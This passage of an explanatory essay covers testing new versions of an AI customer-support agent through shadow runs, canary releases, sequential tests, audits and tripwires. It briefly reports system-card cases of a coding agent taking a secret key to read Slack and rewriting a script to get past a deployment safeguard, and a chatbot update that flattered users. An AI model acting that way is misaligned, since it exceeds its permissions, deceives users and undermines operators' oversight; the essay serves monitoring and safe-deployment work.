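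OpenAI makes this kind of comparison for its coding agent, Codex. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each continued the same 54,218 recorded tasks. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for severe misbehaviour, defined as something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Even if the simulation concealed half of all such actions, the ratio would still be right, provided it concealed the same share for both models. Milder flags also fell, from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%, but these totals hide an increase in flags for searching for credentials.

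The support agent issues wrong refunds in one conversation in a hundred, while most of the faults OpenAI tracks occur in fewer than one reply in a thousand, so the company running it can use much smaller samples than these studies did. Wrong refunds are also easier to grade because a refund is a visible action. Some of OpenAI's graders read the model's private reasoning, which a company that rents its model may not be able to see.

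Time is a greater difficulty. The researchers checked the GPT-5.4 forecasts against conversations from the second and third weeks after release. An agent that proposes a change every week could have two more candidates waiting by then. The age of the sample also matters, because misbehaviour rates within a single deployment often varied more from week to week than between successive models, although OpenAI was also adjusting its system prompts then. The researchers now think that sampling the most recent traffic may have been better than using their wider window.

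Recordings can also lose information when the operator removes personal details. OpenAI suspected that this caused false alarms about fabricated facts in its tests of GPT-5.5. With the support agent, a grader may instead miss a real fault, such as the candidate disclosing another customer's data, if placeholders have replaced every name and address. Mirrored requests keep the real details, but the company must then protect the shadow logs as carefully as the live ones.

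Some testers have no logs, such as an outside auditor or a start-up with no customers yet. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT models. They had newer models regenerate the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the live rate 95% of the time. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private logs. Forecasts from WildChat also identified which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

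That may be good enough for auditing ordinary chatbots, but it is poor evidence about agents. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with tools and multi-step work. Two thirds of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and presumably hardly any involved looking up an order or making a payment. A company with its own support logs has little reason to use public logs.

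### Live tools, fake tools and simulated tools

A shadow candidate's tool calls can do harm even if nobody reads its replies. If it had access to the live payment tool, it would pay some customers twice and pay others whom the incumbent had refused. OpenAI reports that Astra, working with simulated tools, took a secret key from a running service in one task and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat system. In another task, it found a safeguard that blocked the deployment it had been asked for, rewrote the script to allow an exception, and tried to deploy. If the tools had been live, the test itself could have caused these incidents.

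Fake tools prevent such harm, but they can change what the agent does. The simplest kind returns answers based on recordings. *MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) describes a payment service that declines any charge above $100. A fake built from recorded traffic approved a charge of $100.01 because the recordings contained no refusals. Across 110 test scenarios, fakes of this kind returned the right values in at most 1%. That overstates the problem for everyday requests, since the scenarios concentrate on unusual cases and the recordings lacked the content of the service's responses. But a more elaborate method that had real responses to copy still returned the right values in only 7%.

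Zhang's alternative is to have a language model simulate the service. The model returned the right values in 93% of scenarios when it could read the service's source code, and in 18% when it couldn't. Each request took between 1.5 and 3 seconds. A company can supply the code for an order system it owns, but may not be able to supply an outside payment provider's code.

OpenAI's tool simulator is also a language model. Coding agents are a hard case for it, since one session can include hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and services outside the conversation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes four aids that make its answers more realistic:

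- The simulator can read the original session, including what the real tools returned. It gives an identical call the identical answer and works out a plausible one for a similar call. This also reproduces temporary outages, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
- It has a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and can run commands there that don't need a network.
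- It can search a database of tool calls and responses from other sessions.
- It has read-only access to network services, so it can look up what a call would probably have returned.

The researchers tested the simulator on sessions drawn from about 120,000 by OpenAI employees. A judge model was given one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the four aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. Guessing would give 50%.

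This result is limited because the judge and the simulator were the same model, GPT-5.4, and the sample included only sessions for which the complete state of the code was available. A judge may also miss a difference that affects the agent's behaviour. The more convincing evidence comes from running GPT-5.4 on its own past sessions, where its rates of misbehaviour with simulated tools were close to the real ones. The realism does not necessarily extend to the next model. In the Astra tests, a different judge picked the simulated run 42.6% of the time. An unconvincing tool could also lead the candidate to recognise that it is being tested, although in ordinary chats GPT-5.2 classified regenerated conversations as tests no more often than real ones.

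In the support agent's shadow run, the refund tool should record the requested amount and return a confirmation without paying anything. The order lookup should return the order as it stood before the incumbent acted. A live lookup wouldn't change the order, but if the incumbent had just granted a refund, the lookup would show it, and the candidate might refuse a refund that it would otherwise have granted.

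### Ten thousand mirrored conversations

Suppose the company mirrors 10,000 conversations, half a day's traffic, and the candidate behaves as it would in live use. The expected number of wrong refunds is about 100 for the incumbent and 150 for the candidate. If each configuration had handled a separate group of 10,000 customers, the excess of 50 would have a standard error of about 16 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19 to 81. That is enough to show that the candidate is worse, but not to estimate precisely how much worse.

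In a shadow run, both configurations handle the same conversations, and the ones that mislead the incumbent will often mislead the candidate too. The results might look like this:

| | Candidate: no wrong refund | Candidate: wrong refund |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent: no wrong refund | 9,830 | 70 |
| Incumbent: wrong refund | 20 | 80 |

The 80 conversations that both got wrong cancel out, leaving 70 that only one configuration got wrong and 20 that only the other did. The excess is still 50, but its standard error is now √(70 + 20), or about 9.5, and the interval narrows to between 31 and 69. About 3,600 paired conversations would give the same precision as two separate groups of 10,000. The gain depends on the overlap, so pairing would hardly help if the two configurations made their mistakes in unrelated conversations.

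Pairing also saves reviewers' time. When both configurations make the same decision about a refund, both are right or both are wrong, so the decision can't affect the difference between them. Reviewers need to read only the conversations where the decisions differ. Reviewing 300 of these at five minutes each would take 25 hours.

A fake order lookup could hide the entire difference. Say that 60 of the incumbent's wrong refunds and 110 of the candidate's go to customers who were already refunded for the same order. If the fake lookup never shows an earlier refund, these payments look justified to the agent and to a grader who reads the same record. Each configuration then appears to make 40 mistakes, and the candidate seems harmless. Pairing can't correct this, because both configurations receive the same false information.

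The company can detect the problem by also running the incumbent in shadow, with the same fake tools as the candidate. The incumbent makes 100 wrong refunds in live work and only 40 in shadow, so something in the shadow environment must be hiding the other 60. OpenAI's researchers made the same check when they ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The check requires a second set of model calls, but the company needs those anyway for a fair paired comparison.

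The disclosures take longer to find. If they occur in one in 20,000 conversations, a sample of 10,000 has a 39% chance of containing at least one. The chance reaches 95% at about 60,000 conversations, which takes three days to collect if all traffic is mirrored. Even then, the candidate can reveal another customer's data only if the shadow tools return such data.

All of these figures are valid only if the candidate's extra mistakes appear even when customers can't see its answers. A shadow run will not reveal mistakes that depend on customers learning from the candidate's replies which phrasing gets them a refund, however many conversations the company mirrors.

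## Canary release to a small share of real work

In a canary, customers read the candidate's answers and the refunds it grants are real. The operator can see how customers respond to the new instructions, including whether they find a phrasing that reliably gets them money, but those customers are dealing with a version that may be worse than the old one. The operator limits the damage by deciding who gets the candidate, how much work it handles and for how long, what it may do, what to measure, and who can stop it.

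### Who gets the candidate

The company should randomly assign one group of customers to the candidate and another of the same size to the incumbent. A courier strike or a sale will then affect both groups about equally, whereas it would distort a comparison with last week's figures. arc42, which publishes reference material on software architecture, recommends comparing rates or equal-sized groups, because raw totals from a small canary and from everyone else are not comparable.

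Starting with employees, volunteers or customers with small orders is a sensible way to catch gross failures. But the results apply only to people like them. Employees, for instance, are unlikely to try for refunds they aren't owed. The comparison group also has to come from the same pool.

Each customer should stay on one version throughout the canary. *Canary an agent version*, documentation from the agent software vendor Vectara, describes sending about 10% of a support agent's traffic to a new version and splitting it by account to ensure this. If traffic were split by conversation, a customer refused by the current version could start again and reach the new one, making it hard to know which version caused the outcome. The drawback is that ten conversations with one customer are weaker evidence than ten with different customers.

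Even when customers are assigned at random, a canary may underestimate a loophole that would spread by word of mouth at full rollout. If a customer in a 5% canary tells a friend which phrasing exploits the loophole, the friend will probably reach the incumbent, where that phrasing fails.

### What share, and for how long

According to arc42, a canary often receives 1–5% of traffic. At 5%, the support agent's candidate handles 1,000 conversations a day, and the comparison group provides another 1,000. Each customer gets only one version's answer, so the company can't pair the results as it did in the shadow run. To tell a rate *p*₁ from a higher rate *p*₂, it needs about

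*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

conversations in each group. The first number allows a 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test, which asks only whether the candidate is worse. The second gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 1.0% and 1.5%, *n* is about 6,100, or roughly six days of canary traffic. Over those six days the candidate would grant about 30 more wrong refunds than the incumbent would have. At full rollout it would grant 100 more every day.

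The company could instead compare the candidate's conversations with all of the incumbent's, which would reduce the number needed from the candidate to about 3,800. But then someone would have to check around 72,000 of the incumbent's conversations for wrong refunds.

A larger canary would give an answer sooner, at the same cost in wrong refunds, because evidence and harm both accumulate with each conversation:

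| Share on the candidate, with an equal comparison group | Days to reach 6,100 conversations | Extra wrong refunds by then | Extra wrong refunds if the review takes two more days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.1 | 30 | 10 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 30 | 50 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 30 | 100 |

The last column is the best reason to start small. Reviewers need time to identify wrong refunds, and some are found only when the accounts don't add up at the end of the month. Until then, the candidate keeps granting them. A small share also limits the damage if the fault is far worse than expected. Some effects, such as differences between weekdays and weekends, need time more than traffic to detect, so a full week is a better minimum than six days.

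The canary offers much less protection against the disclosures. If the candidate reveals another customer's data in one conversation in 20,000, there is only about a 26% chance that 6,100 conversations will include a disclosure. If none appears, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 2,000, which could still mean up to ten disclosures a day at full rollout. With 5% of conversations going to the candidate, it would take two months to collect the 60,000 needed for a 95% chance of seeing a disclosure.

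### What cloud companies recommend

The cloud providers Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft recommend similar steps. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends starting a new version of an agent at 5–10% of traffic, with separate metrics for each version and a significance test before any decision. AWS also warns against skipping these steps for prompt changes just because they involve no code. Microsoft's *Implement progressive deployment strategies* gives a fuller schedule of 5% for 24 hours, then 25%, 50% and 100% over several days.

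Neither company reports how often such a schedule catches a bad version. For the support agent, in 24 hours at 5%, the candidate would issue about 15 wrong refunds and the comparison group about 10. A test of that difference would detect the fault only about a quarter of the time.

Microsoft's sample script is weaker than its schedule. Every four hours, the script runs the new version on a stored test set. If the scores are within 5% of the baseline, it sends the new version another 20 percentage points of traffic. Otherwise, it restores the old version. Five passes in a row would take the new version from 5% of traffic to full rollout within a day. The script never checks how the live conversations turned out, so it would probably pass the refund instructions each time, just as the gate did.

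Default settings matter more when an agent generates its own new versions. Microsoft's guide to configuring agents on its Foundry platform states that all traffic goes to the newest version by default, and lists the lack of traffic splitting as a limitation. If the support agent's changes were saved there as new versions, each would skip the canary and reach every customer at once. The operator can prevent this by pinning the version in service, and Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* puts that step before creating any candidate. Foundry also has a "draft" setting that keeps a candidate from counting as the newest version. For agents that a company packages itself and Foundry hosts, *Manage hosted agents* shows how to split traffic 90 to 10.

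In November 2026, Microsoft described a procedure close to the one the support agent needs. An optimiser proposes changes to an agent's instructions, skills, tool descriptions or model, an engineer reviews the proposal, and the change goes forward only if it passes held-out tests. The company running the agent has to build the canary routing itself. AWS is warier of automatic changes, and its *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* advises against letting an agent modify itself while it runs, because noisy feedback could make the whole service worse at once. It recommends that operators test each change offline and then introduce it gradually.

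### What the candidate may do

An operator can limit more than the share of traffic. Lonkar also suggests restricting the candidate's tools, the number of tool calls, the kinds of data it can read, its running time and its total budget. A daily cap on the candidate's refunds would limit the company's loss even if customers found a loophole on the first morning. If the order lookup returned only the current customer's own orders, the candidate couldn't use it to reveal anyone else's. This restriction protects customers much better than waiting two months for a disclosure to appear, and the company should keep it after the canary ends.

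Other restrictions make the canary less informative. If a person has to approve every refund above a certain amount, the company won't learn how the candidate handles large refunds alone. The agent may also infer from unusual restrictions that it is on trial.

### Measures that would show the fault

Microsoft points out that a new prompt can change an agent's behaviour while response times and error rates stay the same, so the usual health checks aren't enough. The company running the trial should use the measures it chose beforehand, and reviewers who don't know which version handled a conversation should judge whether a refund was wrong.

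Customer satisfaction is a poor substitute for reviewers' judgements here. A customer who gets a refund by mistake will probably rate the conversation highly, so the fault may raise satisfaction scores.

OpenAI had a similar problem with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's engineers made the update, not the model itself, but they tested it in a live comparison much like a canary, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users seemed to like it, and the offline tests generally looked good.

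None of these tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the signals from users were positive. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The live comparison used the same ratings, so it was likely to favour a model that had learned to please. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the comparison, but a larger one with the same measures would have made the company more confident in the wrong answer.

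OpenAI began rolling out the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. It began restoring the previous version on Monday. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by Tuesday 29 April, with paying users due to follow later that day. Some users therefore had the faulty version for about five days, though the rollback took only about 24 hours of that time.

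### Who may stop it

Lonkar requires an explicit condition for stopping the canary and a person with explicit authority to stop it. At OpenAI, the testers could voice doubts, but others decided whether to launch, and they had encouraging numbers. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on qualitative evidence, even when the live comparison looks good.

For the support agent, it would make sense to let any senior member of the support team pause the candidate without proving that it is worse. A mistaken pause only delays the change by a few days, since the incumbent is still in service and the company can resume the canary after looking into the concern. The candidate should get more traffic only if it produces the evidence that the company decided in advance to require. Neither the agent nor anyone judged on how many changes get through should make either decision.

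### Why daily significance tests mislead

The company will want to check the figures before the six days are over. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a textbook chapter, describes the same pressure in clinical trials, where patients may keep receiving the worse treatment long after researchers have enough evidence. But if the company runs an ordinary significance test every evening and stops the candidate at the first significant result, it will reject many harmless changes.

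A test with a 5% error rate raises a false alarm in 5% of cases if the company runs it once, and each further look at the results adds another chance of a false alarm. *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, cites calculations by Armitage and colleagues in which the error rate rises to 14.2% with five equally spaced looks and 37.4% with 100. Course slides from the University of Washington (2023) give the same figure for five looks. They also show that unequal spacing can raise the rate further, to as much as 22.6% for five looks, because the results then overlap less and each look is closer to a fresh test. These figures are for two-sided tests, but the company's one-sided test has much the same problem.

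Repeated checks are more dangerous when the company is looking for a reason to promote the candidate. Even if the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it could look better by chance at any daily check, and the company would stop testing the first time it did.

Netflix's engineers had this problem with canaries for ordinary software. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, report that developers wanted to find faults early, so they repeatedly ran tests designed to be run only once. To show the effect, Lindon et al. simulated 100 comparisons between two identical versions, testing after every new pair of observations up to 5,000. Two conventional tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the comparisons, and the sequential test they recommend raised none.

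### Limits for planned checks

Medical researchers limit the errors caused by repeated looks at trial data by planning a fixed number of looks and requiring stronger evidence at each one than a single look would need. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* gives one of McPherson's examples, in which a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks keeps the overall error rate at 5%. A threshold of 5% at each look would raise it to nearly 20%.

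The Pocock method uses the same threshold at every look, like McPherson's example. The O'Brien–Fleming method demands very strong evidence early on and relaxes until the final threshold is close to that of a single test. If the company checks the canary after two, four and six days, these methods translate into limits on how many more wrong refunds the candidate's group may have than the comparison group:

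| Check | Expected excess if the candidate's rate is 1.5% | Limit with only one look | Pocock limit | O'Brien–Fleming limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 21 |
| Day 4 | 20 | 16 | 20 | 21 |
| Day 6 | 30 | 20 | 24 | 21 |

The limits are rounded and assume equal groups with an average rate of about 1.25%. The O'Brien–Fleming rule is to stop the candidate if, at any of the three checks, it has made at least 21 more wrong refunds than the current version. The Pocock method has about a 28% chance of stopping this candidate on day 2, compared with 6% under O'Brien–Fleming, but it needs more conversations overall to have the same chance of finding the fault by the end. Since the company can tolerate 30 wrong refunds, O'Brien–Fleming is probably the better choice.

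A later method, alpha spending, lets researchers change the timing and number of looks at the data if they decide in advance how much of the total error rate they will have used at each stage of the trial. However, the results must not influence when they look. A support team will often break that rule, because a run of complaints makes people check the figures.

### Tests that allow checking at any time

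A confidence sequence removes this restriction, so the company can check the results after every conversation and stop whenever it likes. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value if the company calculates it once, at a time fixed in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, recalculated as data arrive, with a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true value.

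Lindon and colleagues apply this idea to whole distributions rather than averages. At Netflix, an average delay could stay the same while a few viewers waited much longer. Similarly, the support agent's average refund might not change even if it occasionally paid out a very large sum. Their method draws a band around each group's distribution and reports a difference as soon as there is a gap between the two bands at any point. With *n* observations and an allowed error α for one group, the band extends above and below the observed distribution by

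0.85 √[(ln(1 + ln *n*) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / *n*].

In one Netflix canary, this method detected slower video starts after about 65 seconds. In another, it took about 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device. The previous method would have taken 30 minutes or more. The new method can also end a canary by showing that any difference is smaller than a tolerance the developers chose in advance. Without such a rule, a test of two equally good versions could run forever.

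Regression adjustment can shorten these tests by removing some of the variation unrelated to the new version. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) reports that the adjustment gave a faster result in a streaming canary that assigned devices to the two versions with equal probability.

The Netflix method works quickly because a streaming service collects a huge number of events. It would be far too slow for the support agent's refund errors. The company wants to detect a difference of half a percentage point, but after 6,100 conversations per group, the uncertainty in the difference would be about 7 points either way. Narrowing that uncertainty to half a point would take about 1.3 million conversations per group.

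For events that arrive slowly, Lindon and colleagues mention comparing each group's share of the events instead. If the two versions are equally prone to error and handle equal numbers of conversations, each wrong refund is equally likely to come from either group. If the candidate's rate is 1.5% and the incumbent's is 1.0%, the candidate will account for 60% of the wrong refunds. The company can test one possibility against the other with a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War:

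1. The company starts with a score of 1.
2. It multiplies the score by 1.2 (0.6/0.5) for each wrong refund in the candidate's group, and by 0.8 (0.4/0.5) for each one in the comparison group.
3. If the score reaches 20, it stops the candidate.

If the versions are equally good, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the company checks it. At the example's rates, the score would reach 20 after about 150 wrong refunds on average, which takes six days. That is about as long as the fixed test takes, but a worse fault would show up much sooner. If the candidate granted wrong refunds in 5% of conversations, the score would reach 20 in less than half a day on average.

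The company can add a lower limit of 0.2, at which it ends the test in the candidate's favour. A candidate with a 1.5% rate would have at most a 20% chance of reaching that limit, and one as good as the incumbent would typically reach it in about four days. A support team can easily follow this rule on a spreadsheet. The rule assumes that errors are independent, so five uses of the same loophole by one customer should count as one error.

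### What exposed customers bear

Most of the extra wrong refunds cost the company money and do the recipient no harm, unless the company later asks for the money back. New instructions could also lead the agent to refuse people who are owed a refund, so the company should review a sample of refusals too. Customers who were wrongly refused because they were in the canary should get their refund without having to complain.

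When the candidate reveals a customer's personal data, such as an address, the customer harmed may not be in the canary or have contacted support that week, and certainly hasn't agreed to take part. Getting consent from the customers in the canary wouldn't protect the people whose data is revealed, which is another reason to restrict what data the candidate can read.

OpenAI did not announce its GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It has since promised to announce such updates and explain their known limitations, and in some cases it plans to try new versions first with users who opt in. Volunteers know they are in a trial, but they may differ from ordinary customers. A company testing a support agent on volunteers would therefore have to divide them at random between the old and new versions.

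For a change in refund instructions, it would be reasonable to tell all customers that an AI agent handles their requests, that the company sometimes tries new versions on some of them, and how to reach a person. Both groups should see the same notice, because a message shown only to the candidate's group could change how those customers behave. The company doesn't need to publish the new instructions, and doing so would help anyone looking for a loophole.

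### Agents that exist only once

Some agents have no traffic to divide. A personal assistant works for one person, and an agent that manages a company's accounts has one set of books. Other agents could in principle run as two versions, but their platform allows only one to be active. In these cases, the operator can't send 5% of customers to the candidate and has to limit the trial in other ways.

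One option is to limit the candidate's permissions. It might be allowed to read the calendar and draft messages but not send them, or to make payments only to known suppliers. The operator can then restore the permissions one at a time. This works best when the risky actions are easy to separate from the useful ones, which is not the case for an accounts agent that has little to do if it can't post entries.

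A person can also approve each consequential action. A support agent with 20,000 conversations a day would need a large team of approvers, but a personal assistant may need only a few approvals. The person's refusals also measure the candidate's quality, provided the incumbent went through the same process. But a tired or busy approver may accept almost everything, and the operator still doesn't learn what the candidate would do unsupervised.

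The operator can also divide the work by time, for instance by choosing at random each morning which version will work that day. Random days are better than a week of the old version followed by a week of the new one, because a busy second week could make the candidate look faulty. Each version should keep its own memory, or notes written by the candidate will influence the incumbent the next day. Even then, the candidate's actions can affect the incumbent's work, since a meeting the candidate booked on Monday is still in the calendar on Tuesday.

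A single agent rarely does enough work to reveal small differences between versions. For an assistant that carries out 20 tasks a day, it would take about 20 months to tell an error rate of 1.5% from 1.0%. Telling 30% from 10% would take about 50 tasks with each version, or five days. A trial period for such an agent can catch bad failures but not slight deterioration. The operator can make the trial safer by setting an expiry date, when the incumbent returns automatically unless someone has reviewed the candidate's work and decided to keep the candidate.

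## Random sampling and tripwires after full rollout

Suppose the new refund instructions pass the canary, and the candidate now handles all 20,000 conversations a day. The company still has reason to check its work, because the canary had only about a 26% chance of including a disclosure, and some faults would not have appeared in a canary of any size.

### Faults that appear late

Some faults are so rare that they appear only at full scale. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people use these models so heavily that events developers never saw are likely to become prominent in service. Something that happens once in a million responses may occur thousands of times a day, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). Customers' requests also change over the year, so a canary run in March does not test how the agent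 handles Christmas deliveries.

A later change can also make a small fault much bigger. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic began sending some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which made the answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that this affected about 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests over its servers raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, two days later. Three weeks of monitoring after 5 August would have shown the fault only at its smaller size.

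Other faults take time to develop. In March 2026, Anthropic changed its coding agent, Claude Code, to clear the model's older reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a bug kept clearing it on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive, but only in those sessions. With the support agent, a loophole takes time to spread among customers, and the decline from accumulated rules is too slow to show up in a short trial.

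Auditing 1% of conversations for 30 days would cover 6,000 conversations, about as many as in the canary, with the same 26% chance of including a disclosure. If the company then stopped, it would miss any fault that began after that. Random sampling with no end date can find late faults too, but it is slow. Auditing 10% for 30 days covers as many conversations as auditing 1% for 300 days, and finds a fault present from the start ten times sooner. It therefore makes sense to audit heavily in the first month and then reduce the rate, but never to zero. The company should pick the conversations at random after they end, so that neither the agent nor the support team can predict which ones will be audited.

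### How long audits take to find a disclosure

At full rollout, the agent handles 20,000 conversations a day and discloses another customer's data about once a day. If the company audits a random 1% of conversations, or 200 a day, it will find the first disclosure after 100 days on average, and by then about 100 will have happened. Auditing 10% cuts both figures to about 10.

These are averages, and the actual wait varies a lot. If sampling is independent, the wait follows a geometric distribution, as *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) notes for the wait until a model gives an unsafe answer to a prompt. With 1% audits, the company has a 50% chance of finding a disclosure within 69 days and a 5% chance of finding none in 300 days.

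All of this assumes that an audit always recognises the fault. If auditors read a share *f* of conversations and recognise a share *r* of the faults they read, a fault happens 1/(*fr*) times on average before anyone notices it. When they miss half, both the wait and the damage double:

| Share audited | Reviewers' time per day, at five minutes each | First disclosure found, if audits recognise all | First disclosure found, if audits recognise half |
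|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 hours | after 100 days and 100 disclosures | after 200 days and 200 disclosures |
| 10% | 167 hours | after 10 days and 10 disclosures | after 20 days and 20 disclosures |
| 100% | 1,667 hours | after 1 day and 1 disclosure | after 2 days and 2 disclosures |

The formula doesn't include the fault's rate. A fault ten times rarer takes ten times as long to find, but it happens the same number of times before the company finds it. By setting the audit rate, the company therefore decides how many times it is prepared to let an unknown fault happen.

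The assumption that an audit misses half of the faults is reasonable if a language model does the auditing. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three model judges that graded web agents. The judges recognised between 84% and 88% of the successes in the shortest third of the agents' sessions, but between 18% and 48% in the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun that analysis, and the figures don't show that length alone caused the drop. The figures also concern successes rather than faults, but they are a good reason to measure a judge's accuracy on long conversations separately.

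One confirmed disclosure is enough to stop the candidate, but measuring the disclosure rate takes far more audits. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* suggests about a million samples to estimate a rate of one in 100,000 reliably. Scaled to the company's rate, that is 200,000 audits, which would take 1,000 days if it audits 1% of conversations. To be 95% confident that the rate after a repair is below the old one, the company would need 60,000 audits without a disclosure, which would take 300 days.

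### Auditing risky conversations more often

The company can find disclosures sooner with the same number of reviewers if it knows which conversations are most likely to contain them. Suppose that in 1,000 conversations a day the agent looks up an order by name instead of by order number, and that 80% of disclosures happen there. The reviewers could use 150 of their 200 daily audits on these conversations and 50 on the other 19,000. The audits would then have a 12% chance of catching a given disclosure, compared with 1% under uniform sampling, and the average wait would fall from 100 days to about 8. But if all the disclosures actually come from the other conversations, the average wait would rise to 380 days.

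Weighted sampling also distorts every rate the company calculates from it, unless the company weights each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. A name lookup has a 15% chance of an audit, so each one in the sample stands for 6.7 name lookups. Any other conversation has a 1 in 380 chance, so each one in the sample stands for 380. Suppose that over ten days the reviewers find 90 wrong refunds among 1,500 name lookups and 6 among 500 other conversations. The raw rate is 96 in 2,000, or 4.8%. With the weights, the estimate is 90 × 6.7 + 6 × 380, or about 2,880 wrong refunds in 200,000 conversations. That is 1.4%, close to the true rate of 1.5%.

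The corrected refund figure is less precise than one from a uniform sample, because most of it comes from six cases. Its standard error is about 0.47 percentage points, compared with 0.27 for 2,000 conversations drawn uniformly. However, the non-uniform sample lets the company find disclosures faster.

Pinterest, an image-sharing site, has used this method every day for more than a year to estimate how many views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, make an item's chance of selection proportional to its views multiplied by a model's risk score. They add a small constant to the score so that low-scoring items still have some chance of selection. The score affects which items the system samples, but not how it labels them. If the score gets worse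 at picking out violations, the estimates become less precise but not biased. Meta also samples more heavily where it expects more violations.

Weighting helps less when the outcome is common. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues of estimating an agent's overall success rate, uniform auditing had a variance only 7.7% higher than the best possible allocation. Combining a model judge with random human audits helped more. This method predicts a result for every case from the judge's verdict, and people then check a random sample. It weights each prediction error they find by the inverse of the case's chance of selection, and uses the average error to correct the predictions. The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, provided every case has a known, non-zero chance of an audit. When people checked 12% of cases, the estimated success rates were off by about 0.02 on average.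 Reusing the judge's error rates from an earlier set of labelled cases gave errors of 0.08 to 0.19.

### Three kinds of tripwire

Audits find faults that nobody has thought of. Once the company knows what a fault looks like, it can set a tripwire for it on all traffic.

A deterministic tripwire is a rule that ordinary code can check, such as whether the agent has tried to use a forbidden permission or passed a spending cap. For the disclosures, the code could compare every address and order number in a reply with the customer's account, and block the reply if one belongs to somebody else. That would catch the first disclosure of this kind, probably within a day of full rollout, but it would miss one that the agent put into its own words. Rules can also depend on earlier steps. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives the example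 of an agent that loses permission to send anything outside the company once it has read confidential material in the same session.

A statistical tripwire fires when a rate crosses a limit. A single wrong refund doesn't show that the new version is worse, since the incumbent made them too. The limit has to allow for repeated checks, as in the canary.

The company can adapt Wald's score from the canary to compare the rate of wrong refunds in audited conversations with the incumbent's known 1.0%. It multiplies the score by 1.5 for each audited conversation with a wrong refund and by 0.995 for each one without, and the tripwire fires when the score reaches 20. If the true rate is 1.5%, the tripwire takes about 2,800 audits to fire, or 14 days at 200 a day, and the candidate grants about 1,400 extra wrong refunds meanwhile. The canary would probably have found the same fault after about 30 extra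 wrong refunds.

A courier strike could also set off this tripwire even if the candidate had no fault. Keeping a comparison group on the incumbent, as in the canary, would largely prevent such false alarms, but with 100 audits a day from each group the test would take about 60 days.

A judged tripwire fires when a model reads a transcript and flags it. The model can recognise a disclosure however it is worded, or an improper refund that no simple rule describes, but it makes mistakes on individual cases.

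### When most alarms are false

Suppose a model checks all 20,000 conversations a day for disclosures. It flags 90% of real disclosures (its sensitivity) and 0.1% of harmless conversations (its false-positive rate). With one disclosure a day, it raises 0.9 true alarms and about 20 false ones, so only about 4% of its alarms are real.

If any alarm could revert the candidate, a harmless candidate would last about 70 minutes on average before a false alarm reverted it. The same alarms are very useful for human review, though. Reading 21 flagged transcripts takes less than two hours a day and finds 90% of the disclosures, whereas 200 random audits take 17 hours and find 1%. The random audits are still necessary because they find faults the detector wasn't built for and show how much it misses.

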